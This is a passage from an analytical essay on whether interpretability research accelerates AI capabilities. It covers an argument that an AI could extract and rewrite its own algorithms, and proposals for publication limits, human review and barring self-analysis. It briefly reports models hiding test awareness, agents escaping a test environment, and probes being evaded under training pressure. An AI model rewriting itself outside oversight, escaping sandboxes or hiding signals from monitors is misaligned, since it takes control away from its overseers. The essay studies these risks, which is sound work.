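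Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where people have to judge the results, because people's mistakes let the AI's mistakes through. One of their examples of a hard-to-supervise task is finding out what a model knows but doesn't say. Explaining an unfamiliar model is often hard to supervise too. Khan and colleagues could check their agents' answers because they knew which programs the circuits followed, but nobody has such an answer key for a language model.

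Even a precise claim can be hard to check. No single experiment can settle a claim about every input, such as the claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism or that a circuit always matches its network.

An explanation can also be misleading without containing a false claim. If an explainer correctly describes 99 of a model's 100 mechanisms but leaves out the dangerous one, every claim it makes will pass a check. To detect the omission, people need to test the whole explanation, for example by checking whether it predicts how often the model fails. ARC's standard requires such a test, but nobody can yet meet that standard for large models.

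Human attention is also limited. ARC is automating more of its technical work, and its bet that finding explanations needn't take much more compute than training depends on an automatic search. But in *Returning to ARC*, Christiano worries that people may not be able to understand AI's solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust and use them. A proof checker helps only once someone has decided what to prove. If an explainer describes a model using a concept no person has thought of, people would have to understand the concept before they could tell which claims about it matter for safety.

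## Whether explaining networks speeds up AI capabilities

An explainer that describes a model in terms no person has thought of could be as useful to the people who build AI as to the people who check it. Some researchers worry that the builders would benefit first. They fear a capability overhang, which is ability latent in existing models, knowledge or hardware that a discovery could release quickly and with few resources. For example, if someone found a change to a program that let every AI chip do ten times as much useful work, everyone who owned chips and heard about the change could have the gain within days, without building a factory or waiting for better chips. That would leave almost no time to prepare for what the faster systems could do.

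### How an AI might rewrite itself

The forum essay *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023) argues that trained networks contain an overhang of this kind. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The essay's author admits to not being an expert on neural networks and to choosing a slightly sensational title, but the argument is clear enough to check. It has four premises:

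1. Trained networks contain useful algorithms that nobody has written down.
2. A capable enough AI could extract them, including the algorithms behind its own thinking.
3. Algorithms written as code are easier to improve and recombine than weights, and could run more cheaply.
4. All of this would happen before the explanations made AI much safer.

If the premises hold, an AI could turn itself into ordinary code, improve the code, and use the improved version to improve it again. A much better model normally requires a huge new training run, but this AI would need little more than a copy of its weights and perhaps a couple of years to study them. It could convert only the parts that reason and plan, and leave others, such as its taste in art, as a network.

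Such an AI might hold back from training a successor because it can't be sure the successor will share its goals, which is the same problem people have with AI. It might avoid that risk by changing its own code directly.

The author defends the fourth premise in two ways. First, fully explaining one AI might not reveal much about how to make AI systems safe in general, or even how to make that one safe. Second, safety training that worked on the original AI might stop working if the AI became much more capable, because its new abilities would give it options that the training never covered.

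For progress to run away, each improvement must lead to a bigger one, a condition the essay writes as k > 1. If k is read as the size of each gain relative to the one before, and the first gain is worth 10 points, then a k of 0.5 produces gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. With a k of 1.2, the tenth gain alone is worth about 52 points. The essay assumes that k can be above 1 but does not estimate it.

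### Whether networks contain anything worth extracting

AI systems sometimes learn things in training that people don't know. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. Researchers there later searched its activations for concepts that human players don't seem to use, and asked four grandmasters to study positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in other positions based on the same concepts. Thomas McGrath, who worked on the study and is now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, cites it in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) as an example of learning from AI systems.

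This supports the first premise, though four players is a very small sample. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because only the players improved, not AlphaZero. The researchers extracted concepts and positions to illustrate them, not an algorithm that somebody could put into a stronger chess program.

Similarly, Goodfire reported in January 2026 that it had used interpretability to identify a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for Alzheimer's. Such a finding could matter a great deal to medicine without making any AI model more capable. McGrath writes that the company wants to learn from specialised scientific models, and that this doesn't require a general superintelligence.

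Some learned algorithms aren't worth extracting. Researchers successfully reverse-engineered a small transformer that does clock arithmetic using sine and cosine waves, but any programmer can do the same calculation exactly in one line of code, with far less computation.

More general abilities may not have a short form. A program that plans by searching through possible actions can be written in a page of code, but to plan well it also needs information about which actions are worth trying. That information could be spread over billions of weights, with no shorter way to write it down. In that case, the extracted planner would be a page of code attached to a very large network, much like the one it came from.

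The second premise has little support so far. Program extraction works on some small networks, especially ones designed as programs, but ARC still can't fully explain a trained network with 432 weights. These limits apply to people and current models, so they are weaker evidence about the more capable AI that the essay discusses.

### Whether extracted algorithms would be better or cheaper

ARC's hand-built networks, which make far fewer errors than the trained ones, are the best evidence for the third premise. People looked inside a network, understood part of it and built a better one, which is what the essay predicts an AI will do to itself.

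The gain is less impressive because the better network for lists of ten numbers is larger, with 726 weights instead of 432. It also has no new ability, since a few lines of ordinary code can find the second-largest number without mistakes.

According to the essay, the shakiest assumption is that extracted algorithms would run efficiently on available hardware. AI chips are extremely good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a network does, but they are much less efficient at running code that takes a different path for each input. OpenAI's weight-sparse models also suggest that making a network readable can make it less efficient, because they need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability.

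There is a limit to the saving as well, unless the AI can rewrite nearly all of itself. If code that is s times cheaper replaces a fraction f of a model's computation, the new cost as a share of the old one is

(1 − f) + f/s.

Replacing 10% of a model's computation with code that needs a thousandth of the compute reduces the total by just under 10%. Reducing the total tenfold would require replacing a little over 90% of the computation this way.

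Improvements in quality don't have this limit. A model that stopped making arithmetic mistakes might succeed at many tasks it used to fail. But models can already get that benefit by using a calculator or writing a short program, which doesn't require interpretability.

### Improvements that researchers credit to interpretability

The best-known case from language models is H3, a design published in December 2022 that replaces most of a transformer's attention with a mechanism called a state space model. Attention compares each word in a text with the others, so the work grows as N² for N words. For H3 it grows roughly as N log N. At 100,000 words, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1.7 million operations instead of 10 billion.

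H3's designers drew on Anthropic's discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", an induction head helps the model write "Okafor" after the next "Mrs". The designers used Anthropic's account to sketch how attention recalls an item paired with an earlier one, a task they wanted H3 to do well. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) quotes the H3 paper and a paper on a successor called Hyena. Hyena's designers credit research on the "mechanistic understanding of Transformers", without which they say their work would have been impossible.

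Acknowledgements like that are generous by convention, so this one can't show that the designers would otherwise have missed the idea. The designs didn't replace transformers. The case study's author thought they probably wouldn't, and a commenter there knew of no gain inspired by interpretability that had lasted as models grew.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), by Christopher Potts of Stanford University, gives a longer list of examples. They range from a 2013 image classifier, whose designers had found a new way to see what a network responds to, to register tokens, blank positions that image transformers can use as scratch space. Potts counts almost any careful study of how networks behave as interpretability, including informal analysis. By that definition, interpretability has contributed to every major advance in AI. In most of these examples, people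 studied a network, chose a better design and then trained it in the usual way. This improves capabilities, but much more slowly than an AI rewriting its own algorithms would.

A newer approach uses interpretability during training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims. Checking claims with a stronger model and a web search is expensive, so the team did it for a limited set and trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the verdicts. One pair of probes finds claims that are probably false. Gemma then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each one, and a second pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections. Those scores are the reward in further training.

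Scoring a correction this way cost about 90 times less than the full check. The complete system, which picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced false claims by 58%. For every 100 that the original model made, the reduction breaks down as follows:

- 10 fewer because training made Gemma less likely to make false claims in the first place
- 35 fewer because corrections appeared in the text while Gemma was still writing it
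- 13 fewer because the corrections fixed the claims themselves.

Most of the improvement therefore came from the checking system that runs alongside the model, and only 10 points came from the new weights. Gemma's scores on standard ability tests stayed about the same. I would call this an easy gain in reliability, useful for both safety and sales. It required only a few probes and no account of how Gemma stores facts.

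Goodfire has a larger ambition, which it calls intentional design: to split each update to a model's weights into parts with readable labels, then keep only the parts that teach what the developer intends. For example, a model trained on examples of somebody solving maths problems while talking like a pirate would ordinarily learn both the maths and the pirate talk, and Goodfire wants to keep only the maths. A model that learned only the intended lesson could need far fewer examples, so success would improve capabilities as well as control. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution (*Don't Fight Backprop*, 2026), Goodfire's researchers agreed that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

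### What explains the recent speed-up

AI progress has accelerated in 2026, which may lead some people to suspect that models have begun to explain and improve themselves. One sign is a faster fall in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

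In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer gw offers a fairly ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. According to gw, OpenAI also had a "compute overhang", meaning computing power it could quickly use for larger training runs. This is a guess from public information, and gw presents it as the default explanation, which any alternative must improve on. If this is right, a capability overhang has already been released without any contribution from interpretability.

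At Anthropic, AI-written research is a more likely cause of faster progress than interpretability. The company's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research, rather than extra computing power, plausibly explains the difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also estimates that extra research labour has sped up progress by about a factor of two, and adds that some recent progress came because improvements were easier to find, for example in reinforcement learning.

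None of these explanations involves reading algorithms out of trained networks. An AI agent can propose a change to the training code, run the experiment and keep the change if the loss falls, without knowing why it worked. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that modern AI's intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, which he calls a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than ordinary software design.

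Outsiders can't rule out that interpretability contributes, because much of the evidence is secret. Cotra and Davidson rely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A small contribution from interpretability would be hard to detect. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Relaxing some of the assumptions changes some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If an interpretability finding had cut the computing power needed for training by 10%, nobody could detect it in these estimates. The lack of documented gains is therefore good evidence against a large effect but almost no evidence against a small one.

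### Whether safety would gain more

Faster progress in AI capabilities needn't make the world less safe if safety research speeds up more. Suppose that, at current rates, researchers need 10 years to make very powerful AI safe, while developers need 8 years to build it. A new interpretability method could shorten both times.

| Speed-up of safety research | Speed-up of capabilities | Years until AI is safe | Years until very powerful AI |
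|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 50% | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 10% | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 50% | 9.1 | 5.3 |

Safety is ready in time only in the third row. An equal speed-up shortens the dangerous period from 2 years to 1.3 but doesn't remove it.

People who favour open research expect something like the third row. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) argued that publishing must help safety relatively more, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. But most people who read machine-learning research want to make models more capable, as the essay itself points out, and some of them may find a better architecture in a result that safety researchers were using for something else.

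Counting past gains doesn't settle whether explaining networks speeds up AI capabilities. Neel Nanda said that interpretability had done little for either capabilities or safety, mostly because researchers weren't yet good at it. Potts made a similar point about safety in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o had become extremely flattering, and people noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, with no known help from circuits or features. Since then, Anthropic has used internal tools to show that some of its models detected tests without mentioning it in their output. That is a better safety result than any Potts could cite, and I know of no equally clear gain in capabilities from the same tools.

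The comparison could change as the tools improve. A researcher quoted in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* thinks reliable safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, with no training. Somebody who could do that would probably also know how to build much better models. On this view, safety and capabilities depend on the same knowledge, as nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs do, so researchers can't study only the safe part.

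Explaining networks seems much more likely to speed up AI capabilities if the explanations are complete than if they are partial. A probe that detects deception, for example, gives a developer few ideas for building a more capable model. Complete explanations would be the most useful for verification, but they are also the most likely to reveal better algorithms. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares guessed that researchers were not yet near such insights, but that they would find serious capability improvements before they understood enough to prevent a disaster.

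One suggestion is to study only what matters for safety, such as a model's values. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, supporters of this approach contrasted it with Anthropic's broad study of transformers, which had inspired the H3 architecture. A critic replied that broad research is more likely to reveal dangers that nobody knew to look for. A guarantee has to cover those dangers, so narrow research can reduce the risk of an overhang only by giving up part of the purpose of complete explanations.

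Using interpretability tools to improve training could also make them worse at oversight, because training favours whatever gets past them. In *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), critics argue that Goodfire's plan doesn't avoid this, since choosing among labelled parts of an update moves the pressure to the parts nobody understands. Goodfire accepts that careless training against a probe has this problem. In the experiment with Gemma, the team scored corrections using a frozen copy of the original model, which training couldn't change. The probes still detected false claims in the trained model. That is encouraging, but deliberate deception is a harder case than false claims, because a model might have a reason to hide the signal.

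Goodfire also suggests using fast tools for training and reserving slower, more thorough ones for testing. This would help only if the two kinds fail for different reasons. McGrath acknowledges that most current tools share assumptions about how networks store features.

Another reply is that developers will keep improving models without understanding them, whatever interpretability researchers do, so holding back would give up safety benefits for very little delay. The fall in OpenAI's loss is consistent with this. One commenter on Soares's essay would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if it meant that everyone who builds models could easily look inside them. Another hoped that advances based on understanding would make models easier to understand. But developers could soon modify such models by trial and error until they were as hard to understand as before, and a system can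 be hard to understand even if each of its components is simple.

Developers may also want interpretability more in future. Most past advances came from trying many changes and keeping the ones that worked. As each trial gets more expensive, an explanation that rules out bad ideas in advance becomes more valuable. But AI agents make trials easier to run, which reduces the need for such explanations, and it isn't obvious which effect will be larger.

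### Whether developers would accept the oversight

In *Barriers to mechanistic interpretability for AGI safety* (2023), the AI researcher Connor Leahy predicts that most interpretability research will advance capabilities and not oversight, because AI developers have no incentive to refuse the gains or submit to control. Leahy argues that this would happen even if the discoveries were equally useful for both. A company saves money as soon as it uses a discovery that makes training 10% cheaper, but finding that a finished model hides its intentions delays a product, so managers have a strong reason to ask for more evidence first.

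Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older safety technique, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made chatbots more helpful and less offensive, which also made them much easier to sell. *Some thoughts on mech interp* argues that any safety benefits have to be weighed against the enormous interest and investment that followed, and that interpretability is likely to speed up capabilities in the same way.

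AI companies' recent behaviour only partly supports Leahy. OpenAI already had a way to monitor its agents' reasoning but wasn't using it during the break-in at Hugging Face. But Anthropic studied Claude Opus 4.6 with internal tools before releasing it, and published findings that made its own safety tests look less reliable. It also gave METR unusually deep access, though it kept the right to decide which evidence METR could publish.

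Developers have also begun to suggest limits on themselves. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a series of capability limits, based partly on loss, and that no developer cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss data too, and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If companies kept to such an agreement, better interpretability would allow them to advance, which would give them a much stronger incentive to invest in oversight than they have now.

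It might also tempt companies to set easy milestones. A company that could advance once its tools "explained" 90% of a model's neurons would have a reason to define "explained" generously. And a limit on loss covers only the first stage of training, so a model could become much more capable in the second stage without crossing it. These are still proposals, so they don't yet show whether Leahy is right about what companies do when keeping a promise is expensive.

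### Narrow explainers and human review

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* expresses hope for a middle level of interpretability rather than an end to the research. This level would be enough to detect deceit but not enough for an AI to rewrite itself. The paper would also leave narrow tools alone. A sparse autoencoder is a very narrow tool, because it lists active features and can't plan anything.

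Someone still has to interpret the output of narrow interpretability tools. OpenAI found that larger models wrote better descriptions of neurons, and many of the newest explainers are general language models. Restricting explainers to small, specialised models would probably make the explanations worse. A general model could also still read the narrow tools' output, so the restriction would have to cover access to the results as well as the tools.

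Human review could control that access, but reviewers would have to recognise a dangerous result. This is difficult even for experts, because a field can take years to work out what follows from a discovery. Anthropic published its work on induction heads to explain how transformers learn from their prompts, and others saw a use for it in designing architectures. Reviewers also couldn't keep up with an AI that produced thousands of findings a day.

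Reviewers would do better to check changes to models than to check every finding. An AI model could analyse networks freely, but people would have to approve any use of a finding to change a model's weights, training code or design. There would be far fewer changes than findings, and each change could come with tests of ability and safety. Reviewers could reject a change that made a model much more capable but no easier to oversee. This protects against a company's carelessness and against an AI that stays within its permissions, but not against other companies that have no such reviewers.

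### Selective publication

Keeping risky results private is meant to stop other companies from using them. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* recommends deciding case by case. Finding another circuit carries very little risk, as do most probes, so researchers can publish those widely. The essay recommends sharing a basic insight into how networks work with a small circle of trusted people first. It also warns against relying on a record of harmless publications, because a few discoveries have most of the impact. Publishing five minor results without harm is therefore weak evidence about what a major one would do.

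Soares would go further and create a network of researchers from different organisations who share results and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Somebody would have to decide who could join and keep track of members who later took jobs building more capable models.

Secrecy has drawbacks even if it works. Nanda thought that strong barriers to publishing would discourage people from entering the field, and that this would do more harm than the capability gains the barriers prevented. Software tools also improve because thousands of people use them, report problems and fix small faults, which can't happen inside a closed group. And the company that made a secret finding can still use it, and that company may be the one best placed to build something dangerous.

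Withholding details to avoid speeding up capabilities also makes safety claims harder to verify, as METR's report on Anthropic shows. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to avoid speeding up other developers, and they may well have succeeded, but readers now have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence. The same problem could arise if proving a model safe required a full description of how it works. Publishing the proof could give away the best ideas behind the model, and withholding it would leave outsiders with only the developer's word. Letting a few trusted auditors see everything is a reasonable compromise, though everyone else would have to trust the auditors instead of checking the proof themselves.

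Secrecy can also fail because other people have the same idea. After a reader warned that an early version of the 2023 essay might give someone the idea of having an AI study itself, the author took it down. OpenAI then published its work on using GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, and the author put the essay back online within about two weeks of writing the first version.

### Barring a system from analysing itself

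The essay's main proposal is that no laboratory should let an advanced AI look at its own weights. Unlike the other safeguards, this one is partly easy to specify. Formal verification can handle a property like "this program never opens the file that contains its weights", at least for the software that controls which files an agent can reach.

A rule against an AI reading its own weights is harder to define when the AI might study an exact copy, an earlier version or a smaller model of the same design. A ban on copies is easy to justify, since a copy has the same algorithms. A separately trained model has different weights, but it may have learned many of the same methods, and a general improvement found in one could work in the other. One company's rule also wouldn't stop other people's AIs from studying open models, which anyone can download.

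The rule also works only if the AI obeys it or can't get around it. The essay's author accepts this, and says that if no safety measures worked, people would already be in too much trouble for self-analysis to matter. OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test environment and run commands on the company's own research computers, so keeping a model away from a file requires practical security as well as a policy.

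A complete ban would harm safety because it would rule out activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, which both start as copies of the model they explain. One such autoencoder revealed Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. A narrower rule would let a copy describe activations to people but not pass the results to an agent that can change training code. This would keep most of the benefit for oversight and block the step from reading an algorithm to rewriting it, on which the essay's argument depends.
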